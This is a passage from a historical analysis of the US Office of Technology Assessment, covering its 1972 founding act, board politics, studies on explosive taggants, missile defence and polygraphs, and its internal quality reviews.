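Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, saw these members as the President's agents. The President would choose the four public members and the head of GAO. The Librarian of Congress, another presidential appointee, would choose the head of the Congressional Research Service. Those six could outvote the four members of Congress when the board picked OTA's director, who would then give the President a seventh vote. Brooks assumed that all seven would do as the President wished. He also left out the Senate, which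 would have had to confirm the public members.

On 8 February 1972 he proposed a board of five senators and five representatives, with three from the majority party and two from the minority in each chamber. His amendment also removed the director's power to start studies and OTA's power to subpoena testimony or documents. The House accepted it by 29 votes to 19.

The scientists lost their seats because Brooks was worried about the President, who would have filled them, not about the scientists themselves. Congress could have kept the seats and appointed the experts itself.

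Some Republicans objected to OTA's cost. H. R. Gross of Iowa called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why GAO could not hire the few people needed. Mosher answered that GAO examined programmes after the money had been spent, whereas OTA would look ahead. The House then passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, while Republicans voted 79 to 76 against.

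At a Senate hearing in March, nearly all the witnesses who discussed OTA's structure wanted experts to have some way of advising the board. John Davis, the Georgia Democrat who had managed the bill in the House, asked for an advisory council, a board with equal numbers from each party, and a non-voting seat on it for the director. Mosher also wanted equal numbers, so that the board would not behave like an ordinary joint committee of Congress. Brooks insisted on a majority-party board and argued that Congress could not let any staff member start work without its approval.

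The Senate largely followed Davis and passed its version in September without debate. President Nixon signed the Act on 13 October. The Senate's change matters for Bimber's theory that an agency with many masters stays neutral. Under Brooks's plan, a party that controlled both chambers would have held six of the board's ten seats, so it could have given OTA orders even though members of both parties oversaw the agency.

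### Who held which powers

The final Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's members split evenly between the majority and minority parties. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress.

**Agenda.** The chairman of any congressional committee could request a study, and so could the Board. The director could start one "in consultation with the Board", a compromise between what Davis and Brooks wanted. Individual members of Congress could not request studies because, as Mosher explained, OTA's work would be too broad for that. A committee's senior minority member had to go through the chairman. Minority members were therefore best protected through the Board, which, according to the covers of OTA's reports, approved projects before they began.

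**Appointment and removal.** The Board appointed the director for six years, the length of three Congresses, but could remove him earlier without proving any fault. Removal took seven of the 12 votes, so neither party could dismiss a director without at least one vote from the other. The Board could still dismiss a director over a report that annoyed both parties.

The parties' equal numbers on the Board did not protect OTA's budget, because the majority party in each chamber could outvote the minority on spending. The Act authorised up to $5 million for the first two years and left later amounts open. OTA's annual funding rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Adjusted for inflation, it nearly quadrupled, peaking in 1992.

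Congress also limited OTA's staff through its annual spending laws. The first limit, for fiscal year 1978, was 130 employees, fewer than the 151 OTA had reported the year before. Congress raised the limit to 139 for 1984 and to 143 for 1985, where it stayed for the next decade. OTA made up for the small staff by hiring contractors, whom its managers considered essential for authoritative work on new fields. The limits kept the agency small, as its critics wanted, and brought more outside specialists into its studies.

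**Duty to explain.** Every March, OTA had to send Congress a report that evaluated technology assessment methods and identified subjects for future study. It also had to give its findings to the committee that had asked for them or to another suitable committee.

Scientists' main formal role was on the Technology Assessment Advisory Council (the Advisory Council). It had ten public members, whom the Board appointed for four-year terms and could reappoint once, plus the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The members elected a chairman from among the ten. The Advisory Council could review a study or its findings "upon request by the Board" and made its recommendations to the Board. The Act gave it no right to see a draft, block a report or publish a dissent. The Advisory Council could bring OTA knowledge and prestige, but it could not check the Board, because it lacked these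 rights and the Board's politicians chose its public members.

Other rules affected both audiences:

| Rule in the Act | Effect for legislators | Effect for scientists |
|---|---|---|
| The Board could issue subpoenas by majority vote; OTA's staff could not | Elected members decided when to use legal force | Staff needed companies to cooperate, unless politicians stepped in |
| Executive agencies had to supply information and technical help when OTA asked | Congress could test what agency witnesses told it | Analysts could work from official data |
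| OTA could not run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities | The office stayed small and did not compete with research agencies | Studies depended mostly on other people's experiments |
| OTA could form task forces and hire outside people and organisations | Congress got specialists without employing them permanently | Experts could contribute without joining the staff |

The rules on publication became weaker as the bill moved through Congress. The House version required OTA's findings to be "made freely available to the public", except for secrets and other material exempt under freedom of information law. The final Act required OTA to give its findings to committees but only permitted it to release them to the public, with similar exceptions. Outsiders therefore had no general right to see a report that embarrassed the people who had ordered it. This suited legislators who wanted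 private advice, but it removed a guarantee that would have helped OTA's credibility with scientists. OTA still sold major reports to the public.

### A study from request to release

OTA's 1980 study of taggants, markers meant to help police trace or detect explosives, shows how the office worked within these rules. In March and May 1979 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1979) held hearings on S. 333, an anti-terrorism bill that would have required manufacturers to put two kinds of taggant in commercial explosives and gunpowder. Identification taggants were microscopic plastic chips with a colour code. Police who found them in the debris could use the code to get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch. Detection taggants would give off a vapour that machines at airports could sense.

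Police generally supported putting taggants in explosives, and manufacturers opposed it. The committee asked OTA to examine seven matters, including the taggants' safety, their cost, their value to police, whether they survived an explosion and how easily criminals could remove them (Office of Technology Assessment, *Taggants in Explosives*, 1980).

A committee requested the study, and the Board's approval gave both parties a say in whether OTA should take it on. Two Republican senators, Ted Stevens and Charles Mathias, sat on the committee in 1979 and on OTA's Board when the report came out. This overlap helped keep the study relevant to the committee, but it also meant that two of the people overseeing OTA belonged to the committee considering the bill.

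OTA recruited a 20-member advisory panel chaired by the dean of Berkeley's law school. It included executives from four makers of explosives or gunpowder, the chief lobbyist of the National Rifle Association, an FBI agent, police officers, an airline pilots' representative, a chemist and a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory. The members criticised the work throughout, but they did not have to endorse the report, and OTA took full responsibility for it.

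That arrangement avoided the deadlock that Blair expected on any panel broad enough to represent every view. A lobbyist and a police officer could serve together because neither had to sign the other's conclusions. The panel's breadth mainly helped make the process legitimate, since the people the bill would affect had a hearing. It also gave OTA technical critics with a strong motive to find mistakes. But scientists without a stake in the bill were a minority, so the panel was not peer review in the academic sense.

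In 1972 Hahn and Chalk expected contractors to carry out most of OTA's assessments while its staff supervised them and wrote summaries. The taggants study came close to that plan, with an OTA manager directing it and a principal investigator from a contractor, Science Applications.

OTA had little time for original research, so the team mostly reviewed existing tests and interviewed manufacturers, miners, police and experts on terrorism. It also sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of an association of police chiefs. Only about 15% replied, and the instructions wrongly implied that a taggant would identify the last legal buyer, when it would actually yield a list of possible buyers. OTA reported both problems and treated the answers with caution. Reporting the problems let readers judge how far to trust the survey, which mattered more to scientists than to senators.

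Earlier field tests by government and industry gave contradictory results on whether investigators could find taggants after a bombing. So OTA supervised a few of its own, in which investigators recovered taggants from cars after explosions. The Act barred OTA from running test facilities, but not from organising experiments.

OTA first asked whether taggants worked and were safe. It then assumed both, and estimated what a programme would cost and how useful it would be. Members could therefore see how much of the case for taggants depended on unfinished tests.

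The identification taggants appeared compatible with dynamite and black powder. But when temperature and taggant concentration were both high, they reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and one type of booster, a charge that sets off other explosives. OTA said that manufacturers could not safely add them to those two products until the problem was resolved. There was almost no evidence on the safety of detection taggants.

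The cost ranged from about $30 million to $268 million a year. Government and industry estimates had differed so widely partly because manufacturers thought the bill covered blasting agents, the cheap explosives that mines use in huge quantities, while the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms planned to exempt them. The two sides had costed different programmes, so OTA did not have to decide which side was lying on this point.

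OTA judged that taggants would help against most bombers but perhaps not against the most sophisticated ones. It acknowledged that it could not calculate how many bombings they would solve or prevent. This part of the study was harder for readers to check than the chemistry. Explosives experts expected criminals to avoid taggants by using other materials, while police and terrorism experts expected most criminals not to bother. OTA agreed with the police and terrorism experts, citing airport screening, which seemed to have deterred hijackers even though they could imagine ways around it, but this analogy is weak evidence about bombers.

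The report included a section on findings that one side or another disputed. Manufacturers wanted more safety tests before Congress considered a law. The Bureau thought a programme could start sooner than OTA estimated, and insisted that trained investigators could read taggants at the scene, whereas OTA thought they would often need a laboratory. Printing these objections helped legislators prepare for the arguments they would hear, and helped specialists distinguish the evidence from OTA's judgement.

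**Review.** External review later became a standard step in OTA's work. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal staff assessment, describes several rounds of it for each report, by people with different backgrounds and views. The 1972 Act did not require these reviews or the study panels that went with them, so a director could adapt them to each subject, but scientists had no legal right to insist on them.

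**The options.** OTA offered Congress three courses of action and stated that their order had no significance:

- Pass a law requiring taggants, with a procedure for deciding when they were ready.
- Delay the law, but encourage the Bureau to continue developing taggants.
- Take no legislative action, and encourage the executive to look for other ways to fight bombers.

OTA recommended none of them, although the Act did not forbid recommendations. During the House debate, supporters had promised that OTA would not tell Congress what to do, but Hahn and Chalk expected that some reports would contain recommendations. Leaving one out kept the decision with members and made it easier for opposing sides to use the same report. OTA still made some judgements. Under the first option, it warned that the Treasury might be the wrong department to decide when taggants were ready, because the Bureau,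 part of the Treasury, had helped to develop them.

The report appeared in April 1980, 11 months after the second hearing. The Board had to approve its release, but the cover carried a disclaimer that members did not necessarily share its views. A senator could therefore allow publication without having to defend every finding to constituents, and a scientist could see that politicians had not formally adopted the conclusions. The disclaimer did not show whether any member had asked for changes beforehand.

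Congress rejected a taggant programme and, instead of taking the middle option of continuing development, stopped funding the Bureau's research. Eighteen years later, the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) summarised OTA's conclusions, and its expert committee considered them in its own work, which suggests that specialists still found the study useful.

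Switzerland began requiring taggants in many commercial explosives in 1980. Between 1984 and 1994, Swiss investigators solved 44% of bombings where they found taggants and 16% of those where they found none. The difference fits OTA's view that taggants would help police, but the cases with taggants may have been easier to solve for other reasons. Switzerland also had only three explosives manufacturers and no mining, so its experience is a poor guide to the costs that had worried American companies.

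## What happened when politicians and scientists pulled OTA in different directions?

Both politicians and scientists caused problems for OTA in its first five years. Senators became so involved in running it that critics called it one man's political instrument. A new director then tried to set its agenda himself, and left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, let Congress choose the subjects but kept its members out of hiring and choosing expert panels. In 1984 the Pentagon tested that arrangement by asking OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

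### Senators with aides inside OTA

The scientists on the Advisory Council learned early that they would have little say. At their first joint meeting with the Board, they began discussing ideas such as how to improve environmental policy. According to Kunkle, Charles Mosher, by then the Board's vice chairman, cut them short and warned that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that OTA was making policy decisions. OTA instead surveyed congressional staff to find subjects to study.

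OTA's first study began after drug manufacturers and government experts gave a Senate health subcommittee contradictory evidence about generic drugs. The subcommittee's chairman, the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Kennedy, also chaired OTA's Board and wanted OTA to settle the dispute. The Board had intended to hear from the Advisory Council before approving any study, but the Council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and OTA's first director, Emilio Daddario, agreed to go ahead.

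Norman (1977), in *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire*, lists the resulting study, which compared supposedly identical drugs from different companies, among OTA's most widely praised work. Skipping the Council does not seem to have damaged the science, but the scientists had learned that senators would decide without them when in a hurry.

Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned as chairman of the Council around the end of 1975. He remained a member until January 1977, when he became President Carter's defence secretary. Kunkle attributes the resignation to the Council's loss of influence. According to Norman, Brown complained in his resignation letter that OTA had become bogged down in trivial studies and had neglected early warning. The two explanations fit together, since the Council was the part of OTA best placed to raise subjects that no committee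 had asked about.

Most of the senators on the Board had their own aides working inside OTA. Some OTA officials complained that political appointees did not belong in a non-partisan office. The arrangement became a scandal after Daddario announced on 18 May 1977 that he would resign. William Safire, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, wrote that Kennedy had forced him out and planned to install an aide, Ellis Mottur, in his place. Daddario denied it, and had long said he would stay only until OTA was running.

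Norman traced Safire's allegations to Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican who had become the Board's vice chairman. She resigned within days, saying that Kennedy and his allies dominated the Board. She had recently lost three arguments with him:

- Kennedy opposed a second term on the Advisory Council for Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, because of his poor attendance. Holt thought the real reason was Bucy's views on policy.
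- Kennedy wanted the Council to review OTA's performance. Holt expected a biased review because she believed the Council was too close to him.
- Kennedy wanted a quick study of the evidence behind a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin. Holt said he only wanted support for his own position.

The parties had equal numbers on the Board, but this did not help Holt. Norman reports that on the few occasions when the Board voted on a major question, the dissenters were the three House Republicans and one House Democrat, Olin Teague. None of the Republican senators joined them. The division was partly between the House and the Senate, and senators of both parties may have had less reason to object while their own aides worked at OTA. Attention to OTA also varied, although Bimber's theory assumes that an agency's many masters all pay attention. Kennedy was probably the Board's most active member,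 while one Republican senator, Richard Schweiker, resigned in June because he no longer had time for OTA.

Nobody in these disputes identified a report that Kennedy had slanted. Norman found that the disputes were more about how OTA operated than about the quality of its work. After Holt left, the Board reappointed Bucy and postponed the Council's review, although the saccharin study went ahead. But outsiders could not tell whether a report came from an analyst or from a senator's aide on OTA's payroll, so the aides' presence was enough to make the charge of slanting plausible.

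The suspicion did not gain OTA any political support in return. In July, Congress cut about $1.6 million from OTA's budget request, leaving just over $7 million, and ordered it to reduce its staff. OTA acknowledged in its *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978) that the cuts hurt morale among employees already spread across nine sites on Capitol Hill.

### A director with his own list

The Board gave scientists a larger role in choosing the next director than the 1972 Act required. Kennedy sent more than 5,000 letters to scientific societies, companies and universities, and the Advisory Council ranked candidates from a field of 219. In October 1977 the Board offered the job to Russell Peterson, a chemist who had worked for DuPont, served as Republican governor of Delaware and chaired the White House's environmental council.

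Before Peterson accepted the job, the heads of the national academies of science and engineering and of the Institute of Medicine told him to refuse unless he could hire and fire his own staff. He took office in January 1978 and stopped Board members from placing their aides at OTA. Two powerful senators, one from each party, objected, and one threatened to halve OTA's budget. Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. Peterson himself gave this account to The New Atlantis more than 25 years later, but Norman had described the placing of aides at the time. The senator did not carry out the threat, and the leaders of the academies thanked Peterson for making OTA more credible.

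Peterson also wanted OTA to look further ahead. He and his staff drew up a list of priorities, based partly on advice they had sought from more than 5,000 outsiders. They proposed large studies of subjects such as water, food, disease prevention and educational technology. The Advisory Council was delighted. The Board had already agreed in 1977 to reserve about a quarter of its assessment money for long-term subjects that Congress might not yet care about.

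But the list also covered population growth and contraception, which upset Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who had taken Schweiker's seat. According to Peterson, Hatch accused him of ethical lapses and extravagance. Peterson resigned in early 1979 to run the National Audubon Society, a conservation group.

It is unclear how much pressure from the Board contributed to Peterson's departure. Kunkle writes that Board members disliked his pursuit of autonomy and that OTA was nearly abolished. Peterson said he left partly to remove a source of antagonism, but also that he had long wanted the Audubon job. His former deputy thought he was too committed an environmentalist to run an office that needed objective analysis. Yet OTA's *Newsletter* (1979) records that on 31 January the Board's outgoing and incoming chairmen, both Democrats, commended him on his first year.

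Peterson's hiring reform lasted after he left, but his attempt to set OTA's agenda did not. Committees could still get the studies they wanted after he stopped the placing of aides on the staff. But a staff that Congress had just cut could not easily serve both their requests and OTA's own list of priorities. Warner (1984) recalls in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* that members had accused OTA of producing too many short analyses under Daddario, and then of neglecting committees for long-range studies under Peterson.

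### Advice on request

John Gibbons, a physicist who had worked at the Oak Ridge laboratory and run an energy centre at the University of Tennessee, took over OTA in 1979. Kunkle reports that many insiders considered him OTA's last chance. Gibbons stopped the cost overruns and introduced an annual survey of what committees needed. According to The New Atlantis, OTA also began to take on a chairman's request only if the committee's senior minority member agreed, which the Act did not require.

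In return, the Board kept its distance from the work. Its members no longer chose the staff or the advisory panels, which the Federation of American Scientists credits with restoring trust in OTA. By 1984 the Board's meetings lasted less than an hour on average, and it usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation. Before releasing a full report, the Board received a memo with the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's answers, so members could see where experts disagreed without having to judge the science themselves.

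Political bargaining continued in private. According to Warner, OTA's staff and Board members' aides settled most disagreements over proposed studies before the Board met. OTA's analysts also suggested subjects to committee staff, who could then request them. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually lobbying for such requests. Gibbons had recovered some of the freedom Peterson wanted, but a committee had to want each study before it could start.

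OTA still made no recommendations, and one leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed clear strategic advice, not lists of options. Gibbons preferred a low profile and usually sent his analysts to testify in his place. Mervis quotes him in *OTA's Gibbons* as saying that committees did not want to hear from "some guy with window dressing".

### Ashton Carter on missile defence

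On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative, but opponents called it Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about the programme, so it commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a future defence secretary who had worked at OTA and was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Carter was about halfway through, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish the paper before a hearing in April 1984.

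The safeguards of the Gibbons years mostly applied to full reports, but this was a background paper. It had no advisory panel of people with opposing interests, and the Board did not have to approve it. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without the Board's permission.

In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) called a defence "near-perfect" if it let through no more than 100 megatons of explosive power, or about 1% of the Soviet arsenal. This was a generous standard, since he estimated that 5 megatons over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

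The new weapons would attack a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines were still burning. At that stage the missile is hot and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But it is on the far side of the world, so the weapons would have to be in space, and a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time away from the launch sites.

Carter sketched an imaginary system to show the scale involved. To keep 28 X-ray lasers within range of 1,400 Soviet missiles at all times, the United States would need about 900 of them in orbit. It would also need 168,000 ground-based interceptors for the warheads that got past the lasers. If the Soviet Union doubled its missiles, the United States would have to double both the lasers and the interceptors.

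He gave four reasons to doubt that any such system could protect the population.

**Cities are much harder to defend than missile silos.** Suppose the Soviet Union has ten warheads, and an American interceptor never misses but can protect only the site where it is based. If the United States wants to save any one of ten silos, it can wait until the attack to choose which one. The attacker does not know which silo that will be and has only one warhead for each, so a single interceptor is enough. But if the United States wants to save every one of ten cities, the attacker can aim all ten warheads at the same city, so each city needs ten interceptors of its own.

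| What the defender wants to save | Interceptors needed against 10 warheads | Interceptors needed against 20 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten silos | 1 | 2 |
| All of ten cities | 100 | 200 |

Lasers in space would not be tied to one city in this way, but they would have other weaknesses.

**Experts had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed weapon.** Engineers could build a missile whose engines burned for less than a minute instead of three, though it would carry about a quarter less payload. The lasers would have little time to hit it, and some beams could not reach a missile that finished burning inside the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could also attack the satellites. It could do both with existing technology, while the United States still had to invent the defence. Because only 1% of the arsenal had to get through, the Soviet Union could try several methods on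 small parts of its force and needed only one to work.

The Soviet Union could retarget its missiles to do the most damage to American society if a defence threatened to disarm it. It had not previously targeted them that way.

**A missile defence would stop only missiles.** Bombers, cruise missiles and smuggled bombs would remain.

Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be the "basis of public expectation or national policy". He presented this as a technical judgement, because nobody could prove what future inventions might do. He set out the arguments for and against more modest defences, such as one that protected only missile silos, but did not choose between them.

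Most of the paper was more cautious than its best-known sentence, which went beyond OTA's usual practice. An engineer can estimate how remote a prospect is, but whether a remote prospect should guide national policy also depends on what the research costs and what else it might achieve. Readers also overlooked the paper's unofficial status. Pressler released the paper on 24 April, and Gibbons, despite his usual reticence, read large parts of it aloud at the Senate hearing the next day. Commentators began to cite it as OTA's verdict.

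### The Pentagon asks for a withdrawal

On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Taft relied on critiques from a study team at the Pentagon's missile defence office, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and from the physicist Robert Jastrow and two colleagues. Warner, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says these critics exhaustively documented the paper's shortcomings, but he does not describe any technical error they found.

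Carter's calculations were open to challenge, but his main conclusion did not depend on how many satellites a defence would need. For simplicity, he assumed that all the Soviet missiles were in one region, and he acknowledged that such a concentration usually increases the number of satellites needed. A more realistic distribution of missiles might have required fewer. To overturn his main conclusion, the critics would have had to show that a defence could stop about 99% of the Soviet arsenal whatever the Soviet Union did in response.

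Carter also wrote that his judgement appeared to be the consensus among informed members of the defence technical community, but Jastrow's letter shows that some prominent physicists disagreed. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* explains that the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, later set up its own study of beam weapons because scientists' views had diverged after Reagan's speech. Physicists could disagree about the promise of particular lasers and still agree that no shield would be perfect, but an advisory panel would probably have made Carter argue for that consensus instead of asserting it.

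Gibbons asked three experts to read the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

Warner complained that none of the three reviewers sympathised with missile defence. He offered evidence only for Townes, who had already told the press that a perfect defence was "quite impractical". Carter had quoted that remark in his paper and had thanked Kent for help, so neither man was a neutral judge of the paper. But they were not hostile outsiders either. Townes often advised the defence secretary and had led two Pentagon studies on where to base new missiles. Anyone qualified to review the paper had probably formed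 a view by 1984, and Gibbons could have answered the charge of bias better by including a qualified supporter of the programme.

The paper also caused a dispute over secrecy. Carter had seen classified material, and a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory complained to Senator Ted Stevens that the paper revealed protected ideas. Carter said the important points rested on well-known physics. He and his OTA manager, Peter Sharfman, had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but they did not get formal clearance. A Pentagon inquiry later found that no Pentagon official was deliberately at fault.

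The Heritage Foundation did not want to abolish OTA. Warner wrote that OTA performed an important function and that its quality control generally seemed as careful as that of its sister agencies. But he accused some of its staff of opposing Reagan's programme and using the authority of Congress to advance a personal agenda, citing Carter's links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned against the programme. Those links are a reason to examine Carter's argument more closely, but they don't show where it was wrong.

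Warner's proposed reforms would have given both experts and politicians more power over OTA's work. The Advisory Council could have commented on every full report, and panel members could have published dissents. The politicians on the board would have nominated some of the panellists and reviewers, and would have had to approve every publication. The approval rule would have prevented papers from being released without approval, as Carter's had been, but the nominations would have restored some of the influence over personnel that had discredited OTA in 1977.

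### Why OTA could refuse

Kennedy still sat on the Board in 1984, but this time OTA's opponents could not plausibly describe the work as his, because senators' aides no longer filled OTA's offices and a Republican had joined a Democrat in requesting the paper. Critics had to attack the views of the author and the staff instead.

The 1977 complaints came from the vice chairman of OTA's own Board, while those in 1984 began with the executive branch, whose claims Congress had created OTA to check. The Pentagon could ask OTA to withdraw the paper, but it could not dismiss Gibbons or cut his budget. Only the Board could remove him, and its Republicans would have needed at least one Democratic vote.

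The Board's even split may also have helped OTA avoid an FBI investigation. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, requested one, but the bureau told Hatch that it could act only if the Board or one of the affected executive agencies asked. The Board did not ask, and the Pentagon was reluctant to because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public and admit that its own offices had been careless. Hatch took his complaint about secrecy to the Senate Ethics Committee instead.

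Congress did not repeat its 1977 cut to OTA's budget, which rose from $14.84 million in fiscal year 1984 to $15.55 million in 1985. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, so neither party could have cut the budget alone. Divided control was the result of elections, so a law creating an advisory body cannot guarantee the same protection.

### What the refusal cost

The paper also hurt OTA's standing with its own advisers. Warner, a critic of the paper, reports that the Advisory Council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the paper and warned him not to publish anything similarly flawed. One member said OTA should have foreseen the controversy and guarded against a slanted conclusion. If Warner's account is fair, the experts who were supposed to lend OTA credibility thought it had not taken enough care.

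The Board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence at a meeting in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out. Stevens, the Board's Republican vice chairman, worried at the meeting that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such a partisan subject. The full report, published in 1985, lists a panel that included Carter and people from Bell Labs and the Sandia weapons laboratory. Warner counted about four opponents of Reagan's programme on the panel for every sympathiser. The New Atlantis judges the report more balanced and thorough than Carter's paper, but the report still gave supporters of missile defence little hope.

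A third report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), examined the technology in more detail. It found that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first real use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. One reason was that programmers probably could not write reliable enough software in the foreseeable future. Democrats in Congress used the report to argue for scaling back the programme.

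This time OTA submitted its findings to the Pentagon for security clearance before publication, as the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* describes. This addressed a fair complaint about the 1984 paper, but it also gave the Pentagon, whose programme OTA was criticising, some control over when the public could read the criticism.

Kunkle writes that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984. The 1985 and 1988 reports were a large exception, since they returned to missile defence, the subject that had caused the trouble, and reached conclusions the administration disliked. Sharfman later said that the main findings of Carter's paper had become conventional wisdom. But OTA did not win back the Republicans who believed it had taken sides, and The New Atlantis reports that many of them still resented the missile defence studies a decade later.

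The resentment was weaker among those who had overseen OTA's work. Stevens and Hatch had been two of OTA's sharpest Republican critics in 1984. By 1995 both strongly supported it, according to the American Physical Society's *APS President's Letter Regarding the OTA* (1995). Both had served on OTA's Board, as very few of their Republican colleagues had.

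## Was OTA trusted, and why was it closed?

Most people who used OTA trusted it, but few members of Congress had ever asked it for anything. When a new Republican majority looked for savings in 1995, too few members defended it.

### How its users rated it

Half of the congressional staff who answered a 1990 survey called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful", according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. The survey measured usefulness rather than trust, and a committee aide can use a report that supports the chairman's bill without believing all of it. But a 1993 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, concluded that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

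OTA's own staff looked harder for faults. For their assessment of May 1993, a team of five examined 18 full reports, two from each of OTA's nine programmes. Two team members read each report and scored many of its features from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The team also paid four former congressional staff, from both parties and both chambers, to judge 12 reports by their own criteria. It interviewed 13 current staff by telephone, commissioned essays from five former OTA project directors and held a one-day workshop with ten outside experts.

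The four former staff agreed most strongly that a good report should be easy to use, objective and timely, but they did not all mean the same thing by "objective". One wanted reliable scientific data and advice from a range of qualified experts, while another wanted a report that favoured no side in the dispute. A study that found strong evidence for one side would satisfy the first, but perhaps not the second.

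| Quality | OTA's team on 18 reports | Congressional staff |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Lapses in six or seven (two chapters give different counts) | The four former staff found lapses in 5 of 12, most of them minor |
| Readability | Ten very good or excellent, eight okay or worse | The former staff found major problems of organisation in a third of the 12 |
| Timeliness | 26 months per report on average | Many current and former staff said reports took too long |
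| Analysis of policy options | Little or none in about eight | Nearly all said that OTA should analyse any options it listed |

Some of the lapses in objectivity were single findings without enough support, but one report was so one-sided that the team thought critics could fairly call it advocacy. The team and the former staff often disagreed about which reports had lapses. Of the ten reports that both groups read, each group found lapses in five, but they agreed about only four, two with lapses and two without. If each group had picked five at random, they would have agreed about five of the ten on average. The counts in the table are therefore a poor guide to how biased OTA was, and another round of review might not have helped, because reviewers could have disagreed in the same way.

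The team found no complaint that OTA consistently took the side of Democrats or Republicans, but one expert at the workshop said OTA usually proposed more federal action and seldom suggested leaving a problem to markets or the states. Only a few of the 18 reports included an option for less federal involvement. The team thought this might be reasonable in advice to Congress, which can act only through the federal government, but warned that readers could see an ideological bias. OTA could be neutral between the parties, as Bimber's theory predicts, and still write reports that favoured government action and gave conservatives no option they would support. This was especially likely while most of the chairmen asking for studies wanted to legislate.

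Seven of the 18 reports also contained recommendations, either openly or by presenting one option much more favourably than the others. This surprised the team, since OTA was known for not making them. Many employees wrongly believed that the 1972 Act prohibited recommendations, and the team could find no written policy on the subject. The team judged the evidence strong enough to justify the recommendations in three of the seven reports. One former project director thought OTA should never recommend anything, while another thought it should try harder to bring about change.

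The policy options were a greater weakness, because OTA offered them instead of recommendations. When the team asked project directors how they had developed and analysed the options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking". Nearly all the directors had spent more time and money describing the problem than comparing solutions. Legislators therefore often received a carefully researched account of an issue and a list of options with little evidence on what each would cost or achieve.

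Readability mattered because congressional staff had little time. The average report was 254 pages, and most current staff said they usually read only the summary. About half the reports had no index, and in some the findings were almost impossible to locate. Members had even less time than their staff. According to The New Atlantis, Gibbons recalled a senator asking whether OTA could fit its one-page summaries onto an index card.

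The average report also took longer than a two-year Congress, so the committee that received it might have a new chairman or a different agenda. OTA could work faster when it had to. A study of plans to explore the Moon and Mars took six months, and one on car fuel economy took 15 months. Experienced directors who already knew something about the subject led both studies.

OTA's managers had picked all 18 reports as examples of good analysis, so the faults were probably at least as common in its other reports. The praise is less reliable. One workshop participant called OTA the best policy analysis group in the US government, but OTA had invited people who knew its work, and some had served on its panels. The current staff the team interviewed were also familiar with OTA's reports. The team did not ask anyone who had ignored OTA why, and it deliberately did not examine whether the reports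 had influenced anything. It could show that OTA's regular users thought well of it, but not how many regular users there were.

The best evidence that scientists trusted OTA is their willingness to help it. The New Atlantis estimates that about 2,000 outside experts contributed to OTA's work each year, roughly ten times as many people as it employed. Some represented companies or campaigns with a reason to influence a report, so their help was not always a sign of trust. Recruiting staff was harder. About 70% of OTA's analysts had advanced degrees, but a former employee recalled that newcomers trained only in science often left within months because they found policy work too ambiguous. After OTA closed, the National Academies hired about 50 of its former staff, which suggests that the country's leading scientific body thought they were competent.

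### Lie detectors and the law

OTA's 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, contributed to the moratorium on the Reagan administration's plan and later to a law on private employers. A congressional committee had asked what the tests could do, why scientists disagreed about them and what affected their accuracy. OTA's staff reviewed the published research, including studies of real and simulated investigations, but did no experiments of their own.

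OTA found that polygraph tests in criminal investigations detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. It found no scientific validity for using them to screen employees to protect secrets. It also found that researchers had only partly developed and tested the theory behind polygraph testing.

Screening employees is harder than investigating suspects because few of the employees are guilty. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom have leaked secrets, and the test is right about 90% of liars and 90% of honest people. It will catch nine leakers, but it will also flag 99 innocent employees, so 11 of every 12 people it flags will be innocent. If detectives give the same test to suspects, half of whom are guilty, nine of every ten people it flags will be guilty. A senator who heard only that the test was "90% accurate" could easily support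 the wrong policy.

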